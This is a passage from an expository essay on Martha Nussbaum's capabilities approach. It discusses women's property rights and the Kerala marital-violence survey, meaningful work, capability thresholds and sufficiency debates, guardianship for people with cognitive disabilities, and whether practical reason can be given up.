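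Because the allotment was random, this is good evidence that the sex of the person in charge changed what the villages received. It is weaker evidence about how much control an ordinary village woman has. The woman who becomes head gains a great deal of control, while the others gain a leader who is more likely to share their concerns. The policy also limits other people's political choices, since no man can stand for a reserved post. Nussbaum accepts such limits, arguing that no society can pursue equality without curtailing some freedoms.

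More political participation does not help a minority that loses every vote. Its members may speak, organize and vote freely and still live under rules they have always opposed, so they need limits on what the majority may decide. The Indian Supreme Court holds that some features of the constitution are so essential that even an amendment cannot remove them. Nussbaum connects this doctrine with the Emergency of the 1970s, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and used its large majority in parliament to pass such amendments. She thinks the central capabilities should have a similar status. This takes some decisions away from current voters, partly so that they cannot take political control away from others.

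### Property, employment and search

In rural South Asia the most important form of property is arable land. Agarwal (1994), in *Gender and Command Over Property*, argues that women's position there cannot improve much unless they have land rights of their own. She thinks better jobs can complement land but not replace it. Equal law is a starting point, but *Women and Human Development* points out that women in many countries often lack the same rights as men to own property or make a contract.

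Nussbaum also distinguishes nominal from effective property rights. In an essay published by the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, she considers a woman who receives money to build a shelter. The money does little for her if she is too ill to build, or if custom or law allows her male relatives to take it.

Movable goods can matter as much as land. When Vasanti, the woman in Nussbaum's example of access to credit, left her abusive husband, she returned to her own family in Gujarat and lived in the shop where her late father had made sewing machine parts. She earned a small income by using one of his old machines to make eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers, who now ran the shop, lent her the money for a second machine. They were generous, but they had wives and children and could have called in the loan or turned her out at any time. SEWA, an Indian organization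 of self-employed women, later helped her get a bank loan in her own name, and she paid her brothers back.

The employment clause covers the right to seek work on equal terms, not a right to a job. Someone who applies for every post during a recession and gets none still has the right it describes. The clause is aimed at the obstacles that Nussbaum lists for women, such as intimidation by their families, discrimination in hiring and sexual harassment at work.

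Freedom from unwarranted search and seizure protects people's control over what they own. A family whose house the police may enter at any hour does not control it in any useful sense, even if the family holds the title. Unlike the clauses on property and employment, which concern getting resources, this one concerns keeping officials away from them. It also helps protect the political part of the capability, because people who oppose a government often meet at home and keep their letters and membership lists there. The word "unwarranted" leaves room for searches with proper legal grounds.

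### Working "as a human being"

Under the clause on work, a person should be able to exercise practical reason in her work and to enter into "meaningful relationships of mutual recognition" with other workers. These conditions apply the two architectonic capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, to work.

Under Nussbaum's wording, a job falls short if it lacks either practical reason or relationships with other workers, even if it pays well. A woman who stitches the same seam all day in a shirt factory, at the speed of the line and with no say in how the work is done, cannot exercise practical reason in her job, though she sits among friends who look after one another. This is true whether a foreman or a computer program sets the pace. A woman who sews shirts at home for a dealer can exercise practical reason, because she decides when to start, in what order to work and how to lay out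 the cloth. But she has no relationships with other workers, because she never meets anyone else who does the job.

Neither woman needs to own the business to meet the conditions. The factory worker would come closer if she and her colleagues could rearrange the tasks and stop the line when something went wrong. It is less clear how much discretion is enough, since some work has to follow a strict procedure. A nurse who counts the instruments after an operation should not improvise, but she can understand why the procedure exists and report it when it fails, which also seems to be an exercise of practical reason.

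Vasanti's loan illustrates both conditions. Nussbaum thinks it was better for Vasanti to owe money to SEWA than to her brothers, even when the debt was large. She went from being a poor relation living on handouts to being a member of a community of women who supported one another, and Nussbaum describes this change as crucial for both practical reason and affiliation. Her trade stayed the same, but she now had independent control over her livelihood.

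Aristotle also saw that bad work can damage people, but he concluded that a good city should not count manual labourers and farmers among its citizens. He argued in the seventh book of the *Politics* that excellence requires leisure, which they lack. Nussbaum points out that this contradicts his own better principle that a city exists to make a good life possible for anyone whatsoever. If drudgery keeps people from living well, that principle gives the city a reason to change the conditions of work. Her tenth capability follows this principle and gives the people Aristotle excluded both a vote and a claim to work that engages their minds.

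Nussbaum explicitly includes practical reason and affiliation in the clause on work, although both are already separate items on the list. This could be criticized as double counting, but if the two pervade the other capabilities, they should appear within them. In most of the other items, the reader has to infer them. She may have named them here because work takes up so much of a person's day, usually under somebody else's direction.

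### What control does for the other capabilities

Control over one's environment supplies many of the external conditions that let people develop and use the other capabilities, although it does not organize them. In her essay on Aristotle, Nussbaum treats money and property both as means of developing an internal ability and as part of the circumstances that let a person exercise it later. For example, income from a family's field may pay for a daughter's schooling, and owning a field as an adult may let her say what she thinks without fear of being thrown out of the house.

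Control is also often fertile in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense, meaning that its benefits tend to spread to other parts of life. They call the opposite a "corrosive disadvantage", one whose harms tend to spread, such as drug addiction, homelessness or perhaps uncontrollable debt. They think public policy should give priority to preventing corrosive disadvantages and building up fertile functionings. They also give self-control as an example of a fertile functioning, but say they only speculated about affiliation, in the sense of having a supportive network of friends.

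Nussbaum complains that Wolff and de-Shalit do not make clear whether the benefits come from a functioning or from a capability, for example from spending time with friends or from knowing that one could call on them. She suspects that they chose the phrase "fertile functioning" partly for its alliteration. In Vasanti's case she speaks of a fertile capability. After getting a bank loan for her sewing, Vasanti made friends, gained self-respect and joined other women in pressing the police to investigate more cases of domestic violence, so the loan also strengthened her part in local politics. In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Nussbaum argues more generally that a woman who can borrow money, or who has property in her own name, can speak out and take part in politics without fearing that her male relatives will leave her destitute.

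Vasanti's first loan also helped her a good deal, but she could not rely on it. Wolff and de-Shalit argue that people need to be able to sustain their functionings over time and be free from worry about losing them. Nussbaum adopts this idea as "capability security" and asks how well a society has protected each capability from the market and from power politics. A government that merely persuaded people that they were safe would not have provided this security.

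### Women's property and violence in Kerala

*Marital Violence, Human Development and Women's Property Status in India* (Panda and Agarwal, 2005) provides the best evidence in this literature on whether property protects women in general. It uses a 2001 survey in the Thiruvananthapuram district of Kerala, a southern Indian state where some castes traditionally passed property down through women. Panda picked six rural and four urban wards and drew 50 households at random from each. Female interviewers asked 502 women aged 15 to 49 who were or had been married whether their husbands had ever hit, kicked, beaten or slapped them, and about psychological violence such as insults and threats.

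Over a third of the women, 36%, reported physical violence at some time in their marriage, and 65% reported psychological violence. The rates differed greatly according to what the woman herself owned:

| Property the woman owned | Number of women | Physical violence | Psychological violence | Odds ratio for physical violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 49% | 84% | 1 |
| Land only | 28 | 18% | 54% | 0.13 |
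| House only | 71 | 10% | 30% | 0.09 |
| House and land | 73 | 7% | 16% | 0.05 |

The last column adjusts for other differences between the women, including household spending, education, both spouses' employment, the husband's drinking and violence in either spouse's childhood home. It compares odds, the chance of violence divided by the chance of no violence. If a woman without property has a 50% chance of suffering violence, her odds are 1. A woman who owns a house but is otherwise the same on every measure has odds of 0.09, or about an 8% chance.

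Panda and Agarwal suggest that a wife who owns a house or a field is visibly able to leave her husband, and that this may restrain him even if she never does. Among the women who suffered physical violence, 12 of the 17 who owned property had left home at some time, compared with 31 of the 162 who owned none. Only 3 of those 12 went back, compared with 21 of the 31. These numbers are small, but they fit the explanation.

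These findings also bear on Nussbaum's complaint about Wolff and de-Shalit. If the mere possibility of leaving deters violence, the capability itself is fertile, even when no one exercises it. Paid work was a less reliable protection. A regular job went with a lower risk of physical violence over the whole marriage, but not with a significantly lower risk of any other kind of violence that Panda and Agarwal measured, and seasonal work made no significant difference. A job may not pay enough to rent a room, and landlords are often suspicious of a woman on her own.

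The survey cannot prove that ownership caused the difference, because women were not assigned houses at random. Parents who put a house in their daughter's name may also choose her husband more carefully, or intervene sooner if he hits her. A violent husband may stop his wife from acquiring property or make her sign it away. Some of the gaps also seem too large for ownership alone to explain. The odds of psychological violence for women with a house were about a hundredth of those for women with neither a house nor land. Owning only land was not associated with a significant difference in physical violence in the previous year.

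Caste does not seem to explain why owners reported less violence, however. Most of the owners came from castes with a tradition of inheritance through women, and those communities might treat wives better. But among women without property, those from these castes reported more physical violence than the others, 57% against 47%. Among owners the rate was about 10% in both groups. So property probably gives some protection, though perhaps less than the table suggests.

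The same survey lends some support to Wolff and de-Shalit's guess about affiliation. The odds of physical violence for women who could turn to their own parents' family were about 0.4 times those for women with nobody to turn to, a substantial difference but smaller than the one for property. If these figures are even roughly right, control over material things protected the women of Kerala from violence more than affiliation did. That would make control more fertile than affiliation in this setting, but not architectonic.

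### Property as a source of power

Property protects its owner partly by giving her power, which she can use against other people. A landlord who owns all the fields around a village can decide who works and who eats, and he may well decide how people vote. The great landowners of India, the zamindars, argued that if justice requires protecting property, it requires protecting their estates too, and early decisions of the Supreme Court gave those estates constitutional protection. Nussbaum thinks those decisions were wrong, as the Court itself later did.

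Nussbaum argues that a theory of justice has to say which freedoms are central, because some freedoms get in the way of others. Being able to hold property is central, but keeping a feudal estate is not, and land reform may be necessary to give the poor the same capability. Similarly, the freedom to make large donations to political campaigns reduces the equal worth of other people's votes, so a government may restrict it. Without such limits, wealth held under the material half of the tenth capability would undermine the political half.

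Nussbaum's list includes both "being able to hold property" and having property rights on an equal basis with others. Where the law gives landlords and labourers the same rights of ownership, they have equal property rights, but a labourer who could never save enough to buy a field still lacks the ability to hold one. Nussbaum's wording does not specify how much property a person needs, or how much is too much.

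Aristotle held that property is like a tool, in that its purpose limits how much of it is useful, so having more is not always better. He criticized the lawgiver Phaleas for proposing equal holdings without asking what amount would help people live well. By this standard, a woman has a strong claim to a house because it keeps her safe, while a zamindar has a weak claim to his hundredth field.

A socialist could go further and ask why anyone needs to own things at all. Having somewhere to go seems to be what protects a woman from a violent husband, and a secure public tenancy might provide that as well as ownership does. Panda and Agarwal write of owning a house or "otherwise having access" to one, though they note that women's shelters can offer only temporary relief. Their survey did not compare owners with secure tenants, so it cannot show whether the two are equally protected.

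Nussbaum also draws on Aristotle to defend private property. He objected to holding all property in common because people cannot be generous without something of their own to give. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti, once her loan had freed her from thinking only about survival, felt that she could be a good person by giving to others. This argument supports letting everyone own something, so it also counts against the landlord, whose tenants have nothing to give.

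## The threshold and how much of each capability justice requires

Nussbaum's thresholds are meant to settle how much property, schooling or say in one's work a person can demand. A claim to any of these means little until someone decides the amount.

### Every person and every capability

Nussbaum holds that a society is minimally just only if every person reaches the threshold for each of the ten capabilities.

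Suppose we could score health and practical reason from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 for each. A woman who runs her own life well but has an untreated illness scores 6 for practical reason and 4 for health, so she is below the threshold for health. Her government could send her to an excellent institution that cures her but decides what she eats, where she lives and when she goes out. Or it could pay for treatment at a local clinic, which restricts her a little and leaves her in moderate health.

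| | Health | Practical reason | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 4 | 6 | 10 | Falls short on health |
| Institution | 9 | 4 | 13 | Falls short on practical reason |
| Clinic | 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |

Under Nussbaum's rule, the clinic gives the woman everything she can claim, while the institution only replaces one injustice with another. Adding up the scores would still favor the institution, because her total there is three points higher.

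The totals also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we scored practical reason from 0 to 100 instead, the woman would have 64 points without treatment, 49 in the institution and 55 with the clinic. The institution would go from the best option to the worst, although nothing in her life had changed. The threshold test gives the same results on both scales because it compares each capability only with its own threshold. This fits Nussbaum's view that the central capabilities differ in kind and have no common measure.

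The test also applies to each person separately. If 999 people score 9 for health and one scores 4, the average is 8.995 and the society still fails.

A pass-or-fail test gives a poor government no guidance on what to do next, because a country where everyone scores 1 on everything and a country where everyone scores 4 both fail. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf, who finds it absurd to worry about people's relationship to nature when they are starving. Nussbaum accepts temporary priorities, so she can agree that food should come first and still insist that the government owes people the other capabilities. But then the test gives the least guidance to the countries furthest from passing it.

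### What welfare cannot buy

Nussbaum holds that governments may not trade the central capabilities for greater prosperity. She compares them to what the philosopher Robert Nozick called side-constraints, which are limits on how anyone may pursue a goal. If free speech is a side-constraint, a government may not silence even a few critics to reassure investors and raise everyone's income.

Nozick counted very strong property rights among these constraints, and Sen objected that people should not have to respect such rights when doing so would lead to disaster. Nussbaum thinks his objection shows only that Nozick chose the wrong rights. She allows that an emergency might justify suspending some entitlements, but adds that politicians from Indira Gandhi to George W. Bush have done much to discredit the idea.

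Nussbaum's example of a freedom that is not an entitlement is riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Economists often measure how much something matters to people by how much they would pay for it. A rider may feel that a helmet law is wrecking his life and be willing to pay a lot to avoid it, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Suppose he would pay $500 a year, and each of twenty citizens would give up her vote for $20. A government using this measure could exempt him, disenfranchise them and record a gain of $100. Nussbaum holds that the two losses differ in kind, whatever their size, because no citizen should have to bear the loss of her vote, even if she hardly minds it, whereas the rider has to accept the burden of the helmet law.

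There are other reasons to distrust these prices. The price of a single vote leaves out what a group achieves by voting together. Poor people cannot offer much for anything, and people who have learned to expect nothing from politics will sell their votes cheaply.

Whether riding without a helmet is important is a separate judgment about what belongs on the list, and it depends on how one describes the freedom. A Sikh who wears a turban as a religious duty could say that a helmet law restricts his religion, which the list protects. Nussbaum would have to take his complaint seriously, though how much he would pay for an exemption would still be irrelevant.

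### When every option wrongs someone

Suppose that the poorest families in a region cannot eat properly unless their children work. If the government forces the children to attend school, the families will go hungry. If it lets the children work, they will grow up unable to read. Either way, some people will fall below the threshold for a central capability.

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do in such cases from the "tragic question" of whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Comparing costs and benefits can help with the obvious question. It might favour letting the children work, for example, if hunger would harm them more than illiteracy. But it would then treat their lost schooling as acceptable, and the government would have no reason to think about it further. Someone who asks the tragic question sees that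 the children still have a claim to schooling, and will look for ways to stop the choice from arising again.

The Indian state of Tamil Nadu began serving a nutritious midday meal in its schools, and Kerala adopted the idea. The meal gave parents a reason to send their children to school instead of out to work. Some states also ran schools in several sessions with flexible hours. Nussbaum (2015), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, reports that states which took such measures and reduced corruption came close to enrolling every child in elementary school. In 2001 India's Supreme Court ordered all schools to serve the meal.

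One objection is that a government which has done its best has done nothing wrong. This is weak where earlier governments caused the conflict, for example by neglecting schools for decades. It is stronger when a sudden drought forces officials to choose between two villages and they choose as well as anyone could. "Wrongdoing" seems a harsh word for that, but the people in the village that got no water still went without something they had a claim to. They can reasonably expect the government to make it up to them and to build a reservoir.

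### Equal shares and adequate shares

The threshold for some capabilities depends on what other people have. In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* (2015), the political theorists Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives members of an aristocracy two votes each and everyone else one. The ordinary citizens have as many votes as before. But in a town of 1,000 people, 334 aristocrats could now outvote the other 666, and the law would treat the judgment of ordinary citizens as worth less.

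Nussbaum draws the same conclusion about liberties in general. Nielsen and Axelsen's *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* quotes a passage from *Frontiers of Justice* in which she holds that a society secures political, religious and civil liberties adequately only if it secures them equally, because unequal liberties put some people in a position of "subordination and indignity". For capabilities connected with property, she thinks "enough" seems appropriate. A woman whose house is secure but smaller than her neighbour's is not made subordinate by the difference, as she would be by having half a vote.

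To be adequate, a person's right to vote must be equal to everyone else's and give them a real part in choosing their government. Equality alone is not enough, because everyone could equally lack that part. The constitution of North Korea gives every citizen over 17 an equal right to vote and to stand for election, regardless of sex, property or political views, but Nussbaum calls such a document a showpiece.

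Other cases depend on how one describes the capability. Nussbaum thinks a just society should equally distribute access to the "social bases of health", but not the ability to be healthy, which depends partly on luck that no society could or should remove altogether. A society doesn't need to guarantee even a minimum ability to play basketball.

### Who sets the levels

Nussbaum leaves each nation to set its own thresholds, guided partly by its history and circumstances, but she wants them high. In 2010 India made compulsory schooling an enforceable constitutional right, though many of its schools were in miserable condition and many teachers were corrupt. Nussbaum approves, because states like Kerala had already shown that the goal was attainable.

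Nussbaum also explains why a threshold for education should change over time. Literacy, numeracy, critical thinking and the cultivation of the imagination are nearly constant requirements, but a pupil who received only the elementary schooling that Adam Smith admired in eighteenth-century Scotland would now be unfit for most jobs. Content can also vary between countries, since each needs to teach its own history and languages as well as those of the wider world. The threshold for health varies less because human bodies are much alike.

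Nussbaum no longer accepts national exceptions to free speech like the one she once made for Germany, which bans anti-Semitic publications. Campaigns in India against books about Hinduism, especially Wendy Doniger's *The Hindus*, convinced her that people will abuse any exception based on history to suppress speech they dislike. By 2015 she favoured a high and almost uniform threshold for freedom of speech, religion and association in all countries.

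Nussbaum does not think poverty excuses a low threshold forever. She holds that rich nations are morally obliged to help poor ones, so that no country has to settle for elementary schooling while others send most of their qualified students to university. But she opposes redistribution that bypasses a country's own democratic decisions, and she takes seriously the economist Angus Deaton's argument that foreign aid usually does more harm than good.

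Nussbaum does not set out a threshold for practical reason, but her remarks on other subjects suggest what it could contain. A person would need enough education to think critically and to imagine a life unlike her own. She would also need legal protection for her conscience and worship equal to anyone else's, and some say in any institution that runs her daily life, as when a hospital dietitian consults a patient. Finally, she would need to be able to leave her way of life, since Nussbaum respects a life under an authoritarian religion only if people have firm guarantees of "certain basic opportunities and exit options".

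By this standard, a nun who finished school, knew of other ways to live and could leave her convent tomorrow is above the threshold. A girl whose parents took her out of school at nine, and who would be destitute if she left home, is below it, even if she is content.

Only the legal protections in this threshold need to be equal. Nielsen and Axelsen argue that a person who reflects on her life more deeply than her neighbours does not make them worse at it, so justice requires only that everyone have enough of this capability. But they add that the value of an education in the job market depends on how much education other people have. If every employer asks for a degree, a woman who left school at sixteen may have few ways to live as she wants, even if she has thought carefully about how she wants to live.

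### The same threshold for people who cannot plan alone

The threshold applies to every person, including people who will never be able to speak or plan a day. Nussbaum criticizes theories that base justice on a contract for mutual advantage, because they imagine the parties as roughly equal and independent. The contract theorist David Gauthier says outright that people of unusual need are not party to the moral relationships that the contract supports. Nussbaum replies that everyone depends heavily on others for the first ten to twenty years of life, and many do so again in old age. In her Tanner Lectures, Nussbaum (2003) extends the criticism to Rawls. She argues that his view of a person as essentially a rational being makes it hard to explain why people with mental disabilities are equal citizens, and that it also misdescribes everyone else as they grow up and decline.

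Nussbaum wants the same list and the same threshold for people with severe cognitive disabilities. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities*, Nussbaum (2009) argues that the law must give them truly equal political and civil rights and truly equal access to education, even when that education is costly and requires very different teaching. A shorter list or a lower threshold would make it easy for a government to stop trying. For example, officials who assume that a child with Down syndrome cannot learn to read will not pay for lessons that might teach the child to read.

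Where help is not enough, a guardian may act for the person. The literary scholar Michael Bérubé reports in *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) that Nussbaum would extend this even to voting, entrusting guardians with the votes of adults who cannot vote on their own. Otherwise the law would disqualify a whole group of citizens, and politicians would have no reason to consider their interests.

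The proposal is open to an objection from Nussbaum's own view of equality. A father who votes for himself and for his disabled daughter casts two ballots, as the aristocrats do in Axelsen and Nielsen's example. He is supposed to cast the second in her interest, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can check. Still, if she has no vote, her household has less influence than one with the same number of adults who can all vote, although it may depend far more on public services. Surrogate voting is much easier to defend as a way of getting politicians to attend to her needs than as a way of giving her the capability to take part in politics, since the choice remains her father's.

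Bérubé raises a related worry in *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all*, his reply to Nussbaum. He agrees with her criticism of the social contract but notes that scholars of disability tend to emphasize that disabled people should represent themselves, which is hard to reconcile with guardianship. Many people whom the law now treats as incompetent could vote if someone explained the options in simple terms or helped them with the ballot paper. This support leaves the choice with the voter, so it should come first, and a guardian should vote only on behalf of people who cannot express any political preference.

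Liberals usually hold that the state owes citizens a justification for the principles it enforces. The social contract was a way of showing that everyone has reason to accept those principles, but it seemed to leave out people who cannot reason about them. Nussbaum includes these people by giving up the contract. The philosopher Cynthia Stark, in *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009), raises a different objection to Nussbaum, arguing that without the contract her approach does not adequately meet the demand for justification. Nussbaum hopes that people of different religions and philosophies can all endorse her list. This offers a kind of justification, but one addressed to people who can weigh reasons.

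If some people cannot reach the threshold for practical reason whatever anyone does, then c ≥ t is false for them, and no society can be minimally just. Nussbaum's remark about health suggests a solution. Society could owe everyone equal access to the social bases of planning a life, such as suitable teaching, patient helpers and a conscientious guardian, and leave the result partly to luck. A society could then satisfy the rule, but "the same threshold" would refer to what society provides rather than what the person can do.

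### The debate on sufficiency

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Paula Casal divided it into a positive thesis, that lifting people above some threshold is especially important, and a negative thesis, that inequalities above the threshold do not matter. Nussbaum accepts the positive thesis but not the negative one, because she leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the threshold. Dumitru (2020) reports in *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself* that critics mostly complain that the threshold is arbitrary and that sufficientarians disregard inequalities above it. Nussbaum has to answer the complaint about arbitrariness, but the complaint about inequality mainly applies to people who hold the negative thesis.

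The threshold looks arbitrary because health, education and the other capabilities come in degrees. If the threshold is 5, someone at 4.9 is hardly worse off than someone at 5, yet only the person at 4.9 counts as a victim of injustice. A government that wanted to get as many people as possible to the threshold might spend its whole budget moving a hundred people from 4.9 to 5 and leave ten others at 1.

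Nussbaum's rule does not support this policy, because a society that leaves ten people at 1 fails no matter how many others have crossed the line. A line can be worth drawing even if its exact place is arbitrary. The Indian court's order on school meals sets amounts of calories and protein, which officials update as medical knowledge and resources change. Nobody could show that a child needs exactly that much protein, but a school that served half as much would be failing her.

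Henriksen (2017), in *Defending Sufficientarianism*, tries to avoid what he calls "threshold-fetishism" by sorting capabilities into two bundles, basic needs and the interests people have as members of society, and allowing some priority between them. This would help a government decide what to do first. But if basic needs always took priority, the government of a poor country could put off elections until everyone had enough to eat, and Nussbaum would not accept that.

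It is also hard to know how high to set the threshold. As Nielsen and Axelsen explain, a low threshold, such as the satisfaction of basic needs, makes it obvious why everyone must reach it. But then it is hard to believe that the gap between people who barely manage and the super-rich is irrelevant to justice. With a high threshold, such as contentment, that gap matters less, but it is no longer clear why helping people reach the threshold is so urgent.

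Axelsen and Nielsen themselves propose that people have enough when they are free from "duress", meaning pressure in a central area of life that would impede any normal person's ability to succeed. They set a separate threshold for each area, so people who have plenty in one area can be under duress in another. This lets them answer an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two people who both have plenty apply for a job and the employer rejects one because of his race. Temkin argues that this is unjust although the man still has enough. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that he does not have enough, because no amount of money makes up for being treated as an inferior.

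They explain other troubling inequalities in the same way. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot found that life expectancy rises by about a year and a half for every mile travelled on the subway from central Washington to suburban Maryland. Nielsen and Axelsen see this gap as a sign that some people's lives are too short or their social standing too low, rather than as unjust in itself. Low social standing can itself damage health.

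Axelsen and Nielsen's defence works well for votes, status and discrimination, where falling behind other people leaves someone worse off in absolute terms. An egalitarian could say that they have accepted most egalitarian conclusions and renamed the injustice. The two views reach different conclusions when an inequality harms nobody's standing. Suppose people in one town live to 82 on average and people in another to 92, because the state spends twice as much on the second town's hospitals, and nobody looks down on anyone. If 82 years is enough, Axelsen and Nielsen have to say the state has done nothing unjust, which is hard to accept. Nussbaum can say the state owes both towns equal access to the social bases of health. Axelsen and Nielsen also define duress by what would impede a "normal" person, which is little help in deciding what counts as enough for someone with a severe disability.

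Nussbaum sets high thresholds and accepts that no nation fully meets them all. She compares the list to a constitution, which a country can adopt long before it can live up to it. She argues, following Kant, that people stop trying if they have nothing to hope for. In 1970 hardly anyone would have guessed that same-sex marriage would be legal throughout the United States by 2015. She also quotes Sen, who points out that no government can guarantee everyone's life and liberty, yet nobody concludes from this that there is no right to liberty.

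This is a good defence of high aims, but it makes the rule less useful for comparing countries. If every country fails, the rule does not distinguish one with long waits for psychiatric care from one with a famine. Comparing them would require knowing how many people fall short, by how much and in which capabilities. Nussbaum offers no formula for this, and any formula that produced a single score would have to weigh the capabilities against one another.

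## Handing a choice to others, and what disuse does to the ability to choose

Someone who has reached Nussbaum's threshold for a capability may still not use it, or may let another person decide for her, and Nussbaum thinks a just state should usually allow this. Allowing it is easy to defend when she gives up one activity, such as voting, that she could take up again next year. But if she gives up planning her own life, she would need the ability to plan in order to take it back, so allowing that is harder to defend.

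### Why the state should stop at capability

A city that wants healthier residents could fine people for being unfit, or it could open clinics and swimming pools and teach children to cook. Nussbaum sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for it, because only promoting the capability respects the way people choose to live.

For some functionings, compulsion also defeats its own purpose. In her essay on Aristotle, Nussbaum notes his view that a right result loses part of its value if it is coerced. If the law takes a man's spare grain and gives it to his neighbour, the neighbour eats, but the man has not been generous. Forcing people to pray or be friends is similarly self-defeating. Health is different, since a vaccine works just as well on someone who took it under protest. The case for giving people only the capability to be healthy, without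 requiring them to use it, therefore rests almost entirely on respect for choice. The philosopher Richard Arneson, who also uses the capability approach, thinks governments should make people take up healthy habits. Nussbaum and Sen disagree because they value choice highly.

Functioning still matters to Nussbaum, who says that capabilities would be pointless if people slept all through life. Officials also have to look at what people do, because they can rarely observe a capability directly. Nussbaum infers from the high turnout in Gujarat that its people are able to vote. So if hardly anyone in a district votes, the government has a reason to look for threats, distant polling stations or faulty registers before concluding that people chose to stay at home.

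### The Amish voter and the obedient believer

An Amish man who thinks voting is wrong may abstain all his life, but he stays registered and could vote at the next election if he changed his mind. Even in Australia, which fines people who fail to vote, electoral law accepts a religious duty to abstain as a sufficient excuse.

The Amish man gives up only voting, and nobody votes in his place. A believer who accepts her church's authority may give up much more, letting an elder decide what she reads, how she spends her money and whether she may marry the man she loves. If she has thought about her faith and still holds that God speaks through the elders, her obedience carries out her own conception of the good, even if she seems to an outsider to have abandoned practical reason. Nussbaum accepts such a life on the condition that people have basic opportunities and ways out. Opportunities such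 as schooling and some knowledge of how other people live make it likely that the believer chose her obedience, and the ways out let her stop obeying.

A legal right to leave a community may be of little use to people who would have to leave with nothing. In the 1960s a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, a Christian community that owns everything in common, expelled several members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the property they had worked for years to build up. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed to own nothing individually. They were free to change their beliefs, but they lost any share in the colony's property by doing so. Their use of practical reason therefore depended on the material half of Nussbaum's tenth capability, control over one's environment.

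Catholic religious orders give new members time to leave before they commit permanently. Canon law requires at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before anyone can take permanent ones. If a nun leaves after that, she may be breaking her promise to God, but no liberal state will force her to return. This seems to meet Nussbaum's condition, since the church may demand obedience but the state does not enforce it.

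Leaving can also become much harder over time even when nobody restricts the right to leave. A woman who enters a convent at 25 may have a recent degree and friends in the city. At 55 she has the same legal right to leave, but she may have no savings, no recent work experience and nobody outside to stay with.

### Mill and Raz

Other liberals think the freedom to leave is not enough. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill complained that Calvinists treat self-will as the great human offence and obedience as the whole of human good. He wanted people to choose their own plan of life even where following custom would have served them just as well, partly because he thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him needs no faculty except the ape-like one of imitation.

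Joseph Raz, the Israeli legal philosopher, built a political theory around autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, people are autonomous when they shape their lives through their own successive decisions. This requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz thinks the state should help people live this way.

In *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011), Nussbaum classes Raz with Isaiah Berlin as a "perfectionist" liberal, one who bases political principles on controversial doctrines about value and the good life. She objects that a state founded on such a doctrine fails to respect citizens who reject it. If the state officially holds that an autonomous life is better, it tells the obedient believer that her life is worse, even if it never interferes with her. Nussbaum wants the state to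 take no position on whether autonomous lives are better.

The contrast is less sharp than Nussbaum would like. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, distinguishes liberalism of content, which concerns liberties, equal treatment and democracy, from liberalism of procedure, which justifies those principles without relying on any contested view of the good. Nussbaum is clearly a liberal in the first sense, but Katzer doubts that she is one in the second. He cites a 1992 article in which she treated free choice as itself an important part of the human good. If it is, the believer loses something valuable by obeying. Nussbaum wrote that article before she adopted political liberalism, but she still gives practical reason an organizing role, and Foltin (2025), in *Problém autonómie subjektu v Nussbaumovej teórii spôsobilostí*, still finds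 a tension between her respect for choice and the norms she sets.

### Exceptions

Nussbaum makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to attend school. That exception bears on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. An adult who declines to vote is using a freedom, but a fourteen-year-old whose parents end her schooling may never get the education she would need for her own refusal to be a choice. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court should have asked what the children wanted.

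Respect is another exception. Nussbaum imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can keep or pay back in exchange for respectful treatment. The government humiliates anyone who keeps it. She thinks no government may offer this option, because the list rests on the idea of dignity. She rules out slavery on similar grounds, even if a majority favours it and the slave has signed a contract.

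Nussbaum is more permissive about choices that may destroy a person's capabilities, such as selling an organ, taking hard drugs or boxing without gloves. She rules out damaging children's capabilities, but for adults she leaves most of these cases to ordinary politics. She notes that the resulting compromises do not always make sense. For example, alcohol is legal in the United States although it is extremely destructive, while marijuana was mostly illegal when she wrote.

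### Whether practical reason can be left unused

Suppose a widow of sixty asks her son to look after her bank accounts. He does it well, so she lets him decide about the house, and later about her doctors, her holidays and her visitors. At the start she could have stopped the arrangement at any time. Fifteen years later, though nobody has forced her to do anything, she does not know what she owns, has no opinion about where she should live, and asks him before she accepts an invitation.

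If she had given up the flute instead, she could still decide to take it up again and look for a teacher, because making that decision does not require being able to play. But if she lost practical reason, she could not decide to get it back, because she would need it to notice that the arrangement no longer suited her, imagine another and set about getting it.

The ban on slavery does not cover her, because no contract binds her and her son would hand back the accounts if she asked. Her case is closer to the drug user's, in which free choices gradually reduce the ability to choose. But leaving her case to ordinary politics is hard to reconcile with the threshold. If a just society owes every adult the capability of practical reason, it owes her that capability at seventy-five as well as at sixty, and she may have fallen below the threshold without anyone noticing when.

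The widow could leave all the details to her son and retain her practical reason if she is still able to review the whole arrangement. To do that, she needs some idea of what he does, some idea of the alternatives and enough confidence to say no. So practical reason fits Nussbaum's pattern for the details of a life, but fits it less well for the review, because a person who never reviews anything may lose the ability to do so.

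A government could help without compelling her. For example, it could require banks to send her statements as well as her son, and make his authority over her account lapse unless she renews it every few years. She could renew it without reading the form. If officials insisted that she think about it, they would be requiring a functioning.

### The dispute over paternalism

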